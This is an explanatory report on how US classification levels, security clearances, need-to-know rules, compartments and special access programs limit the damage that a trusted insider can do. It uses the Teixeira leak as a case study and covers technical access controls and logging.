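# Classification levels, compartments and need-to-know: how far they limit the damage a trusted insider can do

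## Clearances and the three classification levels

Classified information is information that a government has judged harmful to release and shows only to people it has approved. In the United States, investigators first look into a person's history and officials weigh what they find. Someone who passes receives a security clearance, which makes them eligible for classified information up to a stated level. Several million soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors hold clearances.

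Vetting sometimes clears the wrong person. In 2010 Shamai Leibowitz, a former contractor for the Federal Bureau of Investigation, received a prison sentence for giving classified material to a blogger. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from the same year, lists his case among several leaks. Investigators can only study the past, and a person may change after passing. So the American system also limits how much protected information each cleared person can in practice get at. Officials grade information by the harm its release would do, close some of it off in compartments, and are supposed to give each person only what the job requires. If these limits work, an insider whom the government wrongly trusted can betray only part of the information.

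Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a presidential directive that binds the executive branch, sets the general rules for classification. Presidents have mostly set American classification policy through such orders. The Congressional Research Service lists twenty between March 1940, under Franklin Roosevelt, and December 2009, and a new order usually repeals earlier ones. Obama's has lasted through three changes of president. No order amending or replacing it appears to have come out by early December 2026, and Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a career guide for cleared workers, treats it as still in force. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems rescinds two other directives, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum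 8.

### Three conditions for access

Under section 4.1 of the order, a person may have access to classified information only if all of these are true:

- an agency head, or someone the head designates, has found the person eligible;
- the person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement;
- the person has a need-to-know, which means that official duties require the particular information.

The eligibility finding concerns the person and does not change with what he or she goes on to read. The agreement restrains people who mean to keep their word or who fear the penalties. Need-to-know is the only condition that officials have to judge separately for each item. Obama defined it as a determination that a prospective recipient requires "specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A misjudged insider has already passed the eligibility test and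 signed the agreement, so need-to-know is almost the only condition that limits such a person, at least on paper.

Access means "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so an analyst with an unlocked cabinet of files has access to all of them, including those the analyst never opens. This is the right thing to measure when assessing insider damage, because an analyst who turns disloyal can start opening the rest.

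Both the clearance and need-to-know requirements have exceptions. An agency may waive need-to-know for historical researchers, former presidents and vice presidents, and some former senior appointees. In an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, an agency head may authorize disclosure to people who are not eligible for access, but must keep the amount disclosed and the number of recipients small. Some of the less sensitive information from foreign governments can go to people who have a need-to-know but no clearance or signed agreement.

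### What the levels mean

The order has three classification levels, which differ only in how much harm an official expects from unauthorized disclosure. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. At every level, the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

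Damage here means harm to the national defense or foreign relations. The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so the official who classifies the information has to judge where one level ends and the next begins. The level does not depend on subject matter. A war plan and the name of a foreign informant may both be Top Secret because disclosing either would cause exceptionally grave damage.

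Agencies may not add levels unless a statute provides for them. Phrases such as "above Top Secret" usually refer to extra restrictions on who may see information that already has one of the three levels. Sensitive compartmented information and special access programs are the main examples.

If an official has significant doubt about which level fits, the lower one applies. If the doubt is about whether to classify at all, the information stays unclassified. However, officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. The rule on whether to classify creates no right enforceable in court, so its effect depends on officials following it.

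### Who classifies, and how markings spread

Few people may make the initial decision to classify information, which the order calls original classification. They are the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and subordinates who have been delegated the authority in writing. Agency heads must keep these delegations to a minimum and report them to the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives that supervises the system. Officials with this authority must take yearly training that covers how to avoid overclassification. Those who miss it lose the authority until they take the training or obtain a waiver.

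Officials with this authority can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and it falls within one of eight subject categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations. The expected harm from disclosure must also meet the standard for one of the levels. The official then sets a date or event at which classification ends. The default is ten years if the official can't determine an earlier date, and the usual maximum is 25 years, though some information, such as the identities of human sources, can stay classified longer. An employee without the authority who writes something that seems to need protection must safeguard it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

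Everyone else who marks documents uses derivative classification, which means restating, paraphrasing or incorporating information that is already classified and carrying its markings into the new document. Suppose an analyst writes a four-paragraph paper, drawing one paragraph from a Secret cable and another from a Top Secret report. The analyst marks those two paragraphs Secret and Top Secret, and marks the other two unclassified if nothing in them needs protection. The analyst also has to list both sources and use the later of their declassification dates. This requires training every two years but no original classification authority.

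Agencies also write classification guides, which set out in advance which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. Staff who follow a guide are classifying derivatively too. In the week after Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand.

One original decision can thus reappear in very many documents. If the first official chose too high a level, later writers must copy the mistake. They may challenge the marking, but they cannot lower it on their own authority.

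### Harmless items that are classified together

Some information is harmful only when combined. Under Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

In a hypothetical case, a naval base's fuel deliveries, the harbor pilot's work schedule and the dates of a farewell event for families are all public. Someone who puts them in one table might work out when a submarine will sail. An official could classify that table while the three sources remain public.

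The rule covers items that are individually unclassified, but its reasoning applies just as well to classified ones. Someone who has read two hundred Secret documents about one program may understand things that no single document contains, and the marking on each document does not reflect this. If breadth of reading adds to the harm, the highest level an insider can open is a poor guide to the damage that person could do.

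### Overclassification

Overclassification means classifying information that needs no protection, or giving it a higher level than the expected harm warrants. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010. According to the Senate report on the bill, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to prevent needless or excessive classification and so promote the sharing of information between agencies and with state, local, tribal and private partners. The act also required inspectors general to assess whether their agencies were following classification policy.

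Obama's order, signed less than a year earlier, already barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. People who hold classified information and believe in good faith that its status is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review, with a further appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. Knowing, willful or negligent overclassification can bring the same kinds of sanction as an unauthorized disclosure, from reprimand to removal.

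This is good evidence that both Congress and the White House recognized a problem, but it does not measure how much classified material should never have been classified. The available figures bear on that only indirectly. The Congressional Research Service reported a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records that were at least 25 years old. Agencies estimated that they spent $8.8 billion on the classification system in fiscal year 2009, of which $44.7 million, or half a percent, went to declassification. Nobody audits those estimates, and they leave out the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and four other intelligence bodies. The backlog does not prove that the original decisions were wrong, since information that needs protection when new may not need it later. It does suggest that agencies have been much better at adding markings than at removing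 them. The amount of classified material is still growing, at least in the Defense Department, where officials introduced a new system to manage it in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

Incentives probably explain much of the tendency to overclassify. An official who marks something too low has made an identifiable mistake if it leaks, while one who marks it too high will usually hear nothing more about it, whatever sanctions the order provides. The rule that doubts should be resolved in favor of less classification helps only if the official admits to having them.

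Overclassification also makes insiders harder to contain. If routine material is Secret, people with routine jobs need Secret clearances, so agencies must clear more people and will misjudge more of them. Each of those people is then one step closer to the material that does deserve its marking. Reducing needless classification would therefore improve security as well as openness, although none of the figures above shows by how much.

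### From investigation to clearance

An agency starts the clearance process for a person whose post requires access, investigators examine the person's background, and officials called adjudicators use the results to decide whether the person is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Automated checks of government and public records continue after the decision, and an alert, such as one about criminal activity, leads to further inquiry.

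A clearance only makes its holder eligible for access to classified material. It does not by itself let them see any, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) points out.

Under the current reform of vetting, GAO explains, the three classification levels require only two tiers of investigation, a moderate tier for Confidential and Secret and a high tier for Top Secret. The high tier also covers sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence about sources, methods or analysis that agencies hold in formal compartments. According to Jones, some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test for certain posts. Otherwise, people inside a compartment have passed the same tier of investigation as anyone else with a Top Secret clearance. Most of a compartment's additional protection must therefore come from limiting who has access.

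The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has a parallel scheme with two access authorizations, L and Q. In the new tiers, L sits with Confidential and Secret, and Q with Top Secret, so the vetting is much the same as elsewhere. The legal basis differs, because agencies must classify, protect and declassify information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, known as Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Obama's order expressly gives the act precedence. A later president could replace that order, but a new order could not override the act.

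For insider risk, the more relevant difference is that Restricted Data is defined by subject matter. The ordinary levels grade information only by how much harm its disclosure could cause, whereas the Energy Department's scheme starts with a subject and grades information within it. This narrows what an insider is likely to have access to a little, because a Q authorization is associated with nuclear work, while a Top Secret clearance doesn't indicate what its holder works on. But nuclear weapons are a large subject, and a person with Q access must still have a need-to-know for any given item.

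### How many people hold a clearance

The latest official count by clearance level found for this report is for October 1, 2019. It comes from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process. The report is public because the Federation of American Scientists requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *how many people have a security clearance* (2021) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

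| October 1, 2019 | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eligible and in access | 1,697,798 | 1,251,958 | 2,949,756 |
| Eligible, not in access | 1,162,079 | 132,102 | 1,294,181 |
| All eligible people | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

Confidential and Secret share a column because the statute requiring the count (reproduced by FindLaw) lets the government treat them as one level. People "in access" have been briefed and given access to classified information. The other 1.3 million passed vetting because they hold sensitive positions and might need access at short notice, many of them in support of the military, but they see nothing classified until that need arises. This distinction is already a crude form of need-to-know. It denies access to about four in ten of those cleared for Confidential or Secret, but to fewer than one in ten of those cleared for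 Top Secret.

More recent totals are not broken down by level. GAO gives about 5.4 million people on October 1, 2022, but that figure includes those eligible only for sensitive positions, so it is not comparable with the 2019 count. Using Pentagon data, ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible early in fiscal year 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal year 2021, while the number with access to classified information had stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million. It attributed part of the growth to service members who keep their eligibility for a time after they leave a cleared post. Earlier, the total had fallen from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 to about 4.2 million in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

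These numbers are best read as approximate. GAO examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to report on clearances for one quarter of 2024 and found 191 of them (63 percent) inaccurate or incomplete. The 63 percent figure is not an error rate for the headcounts, because many of the statistics concerned processing times and the agencies were not chosen as a representative sample.

There are 1.25 million people in access at Top Secret. ClearanceJobs' *how many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) disputed a CNN report that called the number shocking, and suggested that readers might be surprised by how few there are. That may well be so for an employer trying to fill posts, but the number looks very large for a safeguard against insiders. Suppose vetting were wrong about only one in every 100,000 of these people, a rate chosen purely for illustration. About a dozen disloyal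 people would then have Top Secret access. If the level were the only limit, each of them could read every Top Secret document in the government.

Raising a document's classification level limits its potential readers much less than a rule based on job duties could. Anyone with Top Secret access is also eligible for Secret, so a Secret document had at most 2.95 million potential readers in 2019. Reclassifying it as Top Secret would have cut that to 1.25 million, a useful reduction of 58 percent, but perhaps only a few dozen people need a typical document for their work. A specialist in Korean politics and an engineer who designs submarine propellers may both hold Top Secret clearances, but neither has any reason to read the other's files.

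Under the order, agencies must establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance process, and must keep the number of people with access in line with what their missions require. But Section 4.2 also requires them to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who meets the three conditions. The balance between these duties depends on how strictly an agency applies need-to-know, because almost everyone on the inside already meets the other two conditions, eligibility and a signature.

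## Need-to-know: who decides it and how it is enforced

Whoever holds a classified document normally decides whether another cleared person needs it. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) set this rule by defining need-to-know as a decision made by "an authorized holder" of the information. Obama's later order has a similar definition.

Clinton's order also contains a similar term, "need for access", which means that a job requires information at a particular level. An agency decides this when it requests a clearance. Need-to-know is, in principle, decided separately for each document. A translator of Iranian texts may need Secret access all year and still have no need to know what is in most Secret cables, including most of those about Iran.

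### Handing over a paper document

Suppose an engineer asks a colleague for a Top Secret test report that the colleague keeps in a safe.

1. The colleague confirms the engineer's identity and checks that an authorized official has found the engineer eligible at that level. An official briefing booklet, in a copy hosted by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, assigns both checks to the holder.
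2. The colleague asks what the engineer is working on and judges whether the task requires this particular report. An interest in the subject is not enough.
3. If the reason seems weak, the colleague has to challenge it. Clinton made this a duty of every holder.
4. The colleague hands over the report, and the office records the transfer. A memorandum from the Department of Defense (2023) describes the existing requirement for a Top Secret control officer and a system that records receipt, reproduction and transfer.
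5. The engineer returns the report. If the job later stops requiring classified information altogether, the agency must end the engineer's access.

This procedure helps protect against a disloyal engineer. Someone else has to approve each request, requests take time, and a person who asks for reports on ten unrelated subjects will probably attract attention. If a report leaks, investigators can use the log to decide where to look.

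The holder of a classified document decides whether someone else needs to see it, but often knows little about that person's work and may not want to offend a colleague by asking. The procedure also does nothing to restrain a disloyal holder, who already has the document.

Even with paper documents, officials make many need-to-know decisions in advance. Agencies send regular reports to distribution lists, which Obama's order requires them to update at least once a year. Recipients are supposed to tell the distributor when their status changes. If someone changes jobs and forgets to do this, the old office's reports could keep arriving for months.

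The agency that wrote a document may have no say in who eventually reads it, either. Under the same order, an agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the originator, provided the recipients meet the three conditions for access. The originator can prevent this only by marking the document to require its prior permission.

### Searching a shared network

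On a network, a cleared person with an agency-issued account can search for a report and open it once the server checks that the account is valid for that site. Nobody asks what the reader is working on. The person who posted the report decided to let in everyone with that kind of account, perhaps years before this reader was hired.

In practice, readers here decide for themselves whether they need to know, although Clinton's definition assumes that the holder and the recipient are different people. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) quotes the 1995 definition and calls this approach "insufficient" given the growth in digital classified information and in access to it.

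Some security standards have tried to fill the gap by also putting a duty on the reader. For Top Secret information that is also sensitive compartmented information (TS-SCI), people may acquire only what is essential to their assigned duties. This rule helps honest staff and gives supervisors grounds to step in, but it depends on the restraint of the person it is supposed to limit, so it offers almost no protection against an insider who has decided to ignore the rules.

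### The duty to make information accessible

Read strictly, the accessibility duty in section 4.2 of Obama's order doesn't conflict with need-to-know, because it covers only people who already meet that condition. But an agency designing a network has to decide who can open what before anyone knows who will need which facts. An analyst tracing a smuggling route may need a report from an office she has never heard of, and she can't explain why she needs it until she has seen it.

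The order's rules for computer systems have the same two aims. Networks must prevent access by unauthorized people and, to the maximum extent practicable, use common standards and formats that make information easy for qualified people to get. An engineer can test whether an uncleared outsider can get in, but it is much harder to test whether a cleared insider had a good reason to open a page.

Officials also have more reason to worry about withholding a report than about sharing it too widely. If an agency withholds a report and an attack follows, investigators will ask why, but usually nothing happens if it leaves the report open to thousands of people who don't need it. This helps to explain why agencies moved from need-to-know towards "need-to-share" after the attacks of September 2001. A network open to everyone with the right clearance meets the accessibility duty fairly well, but it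 relies on users to open only what they need.

### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. He enlisted in September 2019. Adjudicators approved him for TS-SCI in June 2021, and that October he began the first of two full-time federal tours at the base. His work gave him an account on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the network that carries TS-SCI material.

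According to the Air Force Inspector General, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents, including some with Top Secret markings that described the state of a current war and the location of troops. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. FBI agents arrested him on April 13, 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

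The inspector general's report is dated August 2023, before the plea, and leaves his motives to the criminal investigation. It covers how his unit worked and describes in detail what his colleagues saw.

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence on TS-SCI sites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down.
- On September 15, 2022, a colleague saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. They ordered him to stop taking notes and to "cease all research where he did not have a need to know", and recorded this in a memorandum.
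- On October 25, 2022, at an intelligence briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be TS-SCI information. He said that it was also available from open sources, which his superiors did not believe. They ordered him to "cease and desist" from his "deep dives" and wrote a second memorandum.
- On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence yet again. A third memorandum followed, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After some discussion, the squadron gave security officials a much milder version of events and none of the memoranda.

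Air Force inspectors found no evidence that Airman Teixeira's supervisors knew about his posts on Discord, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, a statement released with the report. The supervisors did know that he was reading material he had no need to read, and they treated it as a disciplinary matter. Three people in the unit understood that they had to report this behavior to security officials and intentionally did not. Some members feared that security might "overreact".

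The squadron had also made Teixeira's behavior harder to question. Under an effort called "know your why", it encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. The Air Force Inspector General judged this improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the specialists needed and left colleagues unsure what a technician was entitled to know. Teixeira attended an intelligence briefing in October, more than a month after he was first ordered to stop his research.

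He had the opportunity on night shifts. When no intelligence mission was running, a crew of three had the TS-SCI facility to themselves, mainly to watch the heating and ventilation system and answer the phones. Some tasks left a person alone for hours. The facility had no controls to monitor print jobs and no local rules about printed material, so anyone on the shift could print large amounts from JWICS without detection.

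Teixeira's background investigation turned up some negative information, but adjudicators approved him anyway, and his unit never received the details. Supervisors who wanted to discipline a Guard member on federal duty had to coordinate with a squadron in Maryland, and some may have written informal memoranda instead to avoid the trouble. Inspectors gathered feedback from 199 members of the wing, who described trusting coworkers without checking their access or need-to-know, leaving classified terminals unlocked and following one another through secure doors. Four in five thought the security training was ineffective.

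The inspector general estimated that prompt reporting would have shortened the disclosures by several months, and the dates support this. Teixeira posted for about fourteen months, and the first recorded sighting came five or six months after he started. If the unit had reported him at once and security officials had cut off his access immediately, that would have prevented roughly the last eight months of disclosures, including all of the photographs. It would not have prevented those of the first five or six months, when only his own judgment of what he needed limited his access to the reports.

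The inspector general names Teixeira's own actions as the primary cause and the unit's failings as contributing factors. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it is less helpful for preventing leaks, because no unit can count on noticing every disloyal person. The wing did not design JWICS, and even a very strict supervisor could not have changed which pages Teixeira could open on it.

### System access and content access

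The Air Force Inspector General reported that many staff believed a TS-SCI clearance and an account on a classified system amounted to approval to read anything they could find on JWICS. This confuses system access, which lets someone log in to a network or work on its equipment, with content access, which lets someone read what is stored there. The inspector general found that IT specialists need system access to maintain a system but do not need content access.

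A technician can maintain a network without being able to read the intelligence on it, just as a plumber can work in a bank's basement without the combination to the vault. An agency can give the technician an account that allows restarting servers, installing updates and testing connections, but not opening intelligence pages. It can also encrypt the files and keep the keys where the technician cannot reach them.

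The separation is never quite complete, because someone who can change permissions may be able to grant themselves more, and a technician sometimes has to open a file to find out why it won't load. Edward Snowden, who took a large number of files from the National Security Agency, had also worked as a system administrator. But the inspector general's account of Teixeira includes no break-in or technical trick. His JWICS access let him view the intelligence directly, so a fairly simple restriction on his user account might have stopped most of what he did.

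### How a network can apply need-to-know

The oldest technical method is an access list, which names the people or groups who may open a folder or site. The server refuses everyone else. This works well for a project with thirty members and an owner who knows them all, but badly for millions of documents, because somebody has to maintain every list. People change jobs and keep their old permissions, and owners tired of handling requests tend to admit whole departments.

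Attribute-based access control replaces the names with a rule. Every user has attributes, such as clearance, compartments, employer and current assignment, and every document has tags, such as level, compartment and subject. When someone tries to open a document, software applies the rule to the user's attributes and the document's tags. The rule might allow access if the user's clearance is high enough, the user has approval for every compartment on the document, and the user's assignment covers the subject.

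In a hypothetical case, a Top Secret report on wartime troop positions is held in one compartment, and three people each have the required clearance and compartment approval.

| User | Clearance | Compartment | Assignment covers the subject | Result under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst assigned to the war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opens |
| Analyst assigned to another region's navies | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
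| Network technician | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

If the software checked only the first two attributes, all three people could read the report. The third check represents need-to-know. When the technician moves to a new post, the personnel office changes one attribute and the network adjusts the technician's access everywhere, without anyone having to edit lists.

The rule depends on authors tagging documents correctly, which they may fail to do when busy, and on managers keeping assignments up to date. Someone also has to decide which assignments cover which subjects. Narrow categories block people with unexpected but legitimate needs, while broad ones still let a disloyal analyst take everything about the war. Attribute-based control therefore moves the need-to-know judgment from each request to the design of the categories, and it can limit what an insider takes to roughly the material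 for one assignment.

One compromise lets users override a refusal by typing a reason, which goes immediately to a reviewer. The analyst on the smuggling case can then get her report within seconds, but someone who overrides forty refusals in a night will have to explain them. This is probably the best way to reconcile need-to-know with the accessibility duty, although it fails if reviewers stop reading the reasons.

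### Logging

Logs record who opened which page, what they searched for and what they printed. They don't change what a person can open, but they may shorten the time that person has to misuse the access. Print logs alone would have done little about Teixeira's early posts, since he was apparently copying and rewriting text then. A log of the pages he viewed would have shown a network technician reading intelligence reports months before he is known to have posted a photograph.

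Such a person is hard to find among honest users because disloyalty is rare. Suppose again that twelve of the 1.25 million people with Top Secret access are disloyal. If monitoring software flags all twelve in a month and wrongly flags one honest person in a thousand, it produces about 1,250 false alarms. About one alert in a hundred is real, and investigators who find nothing in the first few dozen may check the rest less carefully.

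Technical limits on what an account can open make misuse easier to spot. If a technician's account cannot normally open intelligence reports, even one attempt is unusual, and a reviewer doesn't have to guess whether it was part of the job.

### What the Air Force and the Defense Department changed

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the wing's intelligence group off its mission. Other units were still performing that mission when the Air Force released its statement, which Defense One's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023) dates to December 11, 2023.

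In the statement, the Air Force calls clearance levels and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". The reforms it lists include better enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and paper information, clearer duties to report worrying behavior, better security training, and a proper handover of security records when people change assignments. The statement does not describe the new technical controls or give compliance figures, so it shows what the service set out to do but gives little evidence of whether fewer people can now read what they don't need.

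The Defense Department acted sooner, sending a memorandum in the month of the arrest that told every component to check by May 2 whether it was following the existing rules on Top Secret control officers and document records. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin also ordered a 45-day security review, which the department did not publish, according to Federal News Network. On June 30 he issued a second memorandum based on the review.

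That memorandum again required Top Secret control officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it also called for a central register of secure facilities holding compartmented and special access material, and prohibited personal electronic devices inside them. Austin wanted a new joint office for insider threats within 90 days to oversee the monitoring of user activity on military networks. He also ordered a phased plan, due by August 28, 2023, to manage access to classified data. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, reported that this plan was meant to improve need-to-know policies and procedures.

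Of these measures, only the access plan dealt with the reason Teixeira could read the reports in the first place. A ban on phones and cameras in secure rooms would not have stopped him, because he carried paper home, and a register of facilities would not have changed what he could read. Control officers might have helped if the network had sent every Top Secret print job through them. Monitoring could have caught him within weeks if somebody had been looking for technicians who read intelligence.

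Such plans may take effect slowly. The DoD Office of Inspector General counted 690 recommendations that auditors had made over a decade on subjects such as cybersecurity, information security and insider threats, and 185 of them (27 percent) were still open in May 2023. That count covers much more than need-to-know, however, and may include recent recommendations. In an account of the review from Joint Base San Antonio, officials also spoke of balancing security with getting "the right information to the right people at the right time", and the Air Force used almost the same words in December. Any network that enforces need-to-know strictly will sometimes refuse someone who should have access, and officials will then face pressure to loosen it.

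## Sensitive compartmented information and special access programs

The government keeps its most sensitive information in compartments, which are named bodies of information. Whatever their clearance, people can see what is in a compartment only if an official has approved them for it, so need-to-know is not left to whoever holds a document or to the settings of a shared network. Intelligence agencies hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI) this way. The Defense Department and a few others also run special access programs (SAPs), which in the military mostly protect advanced weapons, technologies and operations.

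### Why SCI is not a fourth level

SCI can exist at any classification level. If officials take a Secret document out of its compartment, staff handle it like any other Secret document. "Collateral" is the term for classified information outside the compartments. People probably mistake SCI for a higher level because agencies and employers often write it with Top Secret, as TS-SCI.

SCI compartments mainly protect information about how the government learned something. Suppose a report says that a foreign minister will resign on Friday. The news will be public within days, but if only three people were in the room when the minister decided, the foreign government could infer from the report that one of them is an informant or that the room contains a microphone. An American diplomat may need to know about the resignation without needing to know how it was discovered.

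The Director of National Intelligence oversees the formal control systems for SCI. Most cover one broad way of collecting intelligence and are divided into compartments and sub-compartments. The names of several systems are public.

| Control system | What it protects | Some known compartments |
|---|---|---|
| SI (Special Intelligence) | Intercepted communications | Gamma, which has its own sub-compartments |
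| TK (TALENT KEYHOLE) | Satellites that collect images and signals, and the analysis of what they collect | BLUEFISH, IDITAROD, KANDIK |
| HCS (HUMINT Control System) | Human sources | O (operations), P (product) |
| RSV (Reserve) | New collection methods that the National Reconnaissance Office, the satellite agency, is still developing | Names not public |

These names come largely from manuals more than a decade old, so the current list may differ. Judging by their names, the two HCS compartments separate the running of sources from the resulting reports. An analyst approved only for HCS-P can read what an informant said without seeing how the CIA recruits and meets that person.

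A compartment can also cover a single program. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush started a secret surveillance program, and on October 31 it received its own compartment, STELLARWIND. The codeword became public in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a draft report by the National Security Agency's inspector general.

### Reading in and reading out

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance joins a team that uses satellite images. Investigators have already found her eligible for SCI, but eligibility alone doesn't give her access to any control system. Her new office nominates her for TK, and an official with authority over that access decides whether her job requires it. She may have to take a polygraph.

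If the official approves, the candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement, and a security officer briefs her on what the compartment protects and how to handle it. Staff call this being read in, or indoctrinated. The office then records her access in a register or database.

People with access to sensitive compartmented information may use, store or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the purpose. Intelligence Community Directive 705, from 2010, governs these facilities. Jack Teixeira worked in one at Otis Air National Guard Base, which shows that an approved room protects little if nobody checks what people print there or carry out.

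When the analyst no longer needs TK, a security officer reads her out. She signs the agreement again, and the office ends her access. She still remembers what she has read, and reading her out doesn't recover any copies she took. But she can no longer see new material or go back for old reports, which limits the damage if she turns disloyal later.

### Decoding a real marking

Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, published part of a CIA report when he wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about weak cybersecurity in the agencies. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force had written it in October 2017 about the theft of the agency's hacking tools. In the copy attached to the letter, Wyden (2020), the report carries this marking:

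**TOP SECRET//HCS-O-P/SI//ORCON/NOFORN/FISA**

Double slashes separate the classification level, the control systems and the dissemination markings, which limit a document's distribution. Single slashes separate items of the same kind, and hyphens attach compartments to their control system.

- **TOP SECRET** is the classification level.
- **HCS-O-P** means that the report contains information from both the operations and the product compartments of the human intelligence system.
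- **SI** means that it also contains information from intercepted communications.
- **ORCON**, short for "originator controlled", means that the CIA must agree before another agency passes the report on. This is how intelligence agencies use the originator's right, under Obama's order, to require its prior permission.
- **NOFORN** means that nobody may release the report to foreign nationals.
- **FISA** means that it contains information from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which restricts how agencies may use and share what they collect.

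The marking combines the restrictions on everything in the document, so many paragraphs may contain nothing from a human source. The Justice Department released a redacted excerpt in court filings in 2020.

Suppose five people had asked for the full report in late 2017.

| Reader | Citizenship | Level | Compartments | Do duties require the report? | May read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA counterintelligence officer investigating the theft | American | Top Secret | HCS-O, HCS-P, SI | Yes | Yes |
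| Army officer defending a network against the stolen tools | American | Secret | None | Yes, in part | No: level and compartments |
| CIA engineer rebuilding the network that the thief copied | American | Top Secret | HCS-P, SI | Yes | No: lacks HCS-O |
| British liaison officer investigating the theft's effect on Britain | British | British equivalent of Top Secret | British equivalents | Yes | No: NOFORN |
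| CIA analyst of Korean politics | American | Top Secret | HCS-O, HCS-P, SI | No | No: need-to-know |

The engineer has a good reason to read most of the report but can't, because she isn't approved for HCS-O. She could ask for that approval, or the CIA could give her a version without the paragraphs that require it. The second option is better for security, because she needs to know how the thief got in and probably has no use for details about human sources. The Army officer could likewise get an unclassified or Secret warning that describes only the tools.

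NOFORN excludes a British officer however trustworthy he is. If the CIA wants his help, it can prepare a version of the material it is allowed to release to Britain.

A clerk with a database could turn away the Army officer, the engineer and the British officer without knowing anything about the report's subject. Only the Korea analyst's case requires someone to judge whether the report is relevant to her work. She is also the most dangerous of the four if she is disloyal, because she has every formal approval.

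ORCON and FISA restrict what people do with the report after they receive it. If the CIA gives a copy to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, an agent there must ask the CIA before sending it to a colleague at the Defense Intelligence Agency, even if the colleague has the right clearance, compartments and duties. A prosecutor who wants to use the FISA information in a criminal case needs the Attorney General's permission. Both rules depend on people following them, so neither would stop someone from stealing the report.

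### Who may create a special access program

Section 4.3 of Obama's order allows only six officials, or the principal deputy of each, to create a SAP unless the President authorizes someone else: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Director decides whether to create programs about intelligence sources, methods and activities, except military operational, strategic and tactical programs. Intelligence Community Directive 906 calls the Director's programs controlled access programs.

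Unless a statute requires the program, the official must make two findings:

- the vulnerability of specific information, or the threat to it, is exceptional;
- the normal criteria for access to information at the same level are not enough to protect it.

Importance alone therefore does not justify a SAP. A war plan might not qualify even if leaking it could cause exceptionally grave damage, because ordinary Top Secret controls might protect it well enough. The WikiLeaks Task Force recommended tighter controls on hacking tools, judging the vulnerability of and threat to them "exceptional", which is close to the wording of this test.

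The six officials must keep the number of programs at "an absolute minimum", and the number of people who ordinarily have access to each must be reasonably small. The agency head or principal deputy must review every program each year to check that it still meets the order's requirements. The Information Security Oversight Office gives some outside supervision, but an agency head can limit the office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

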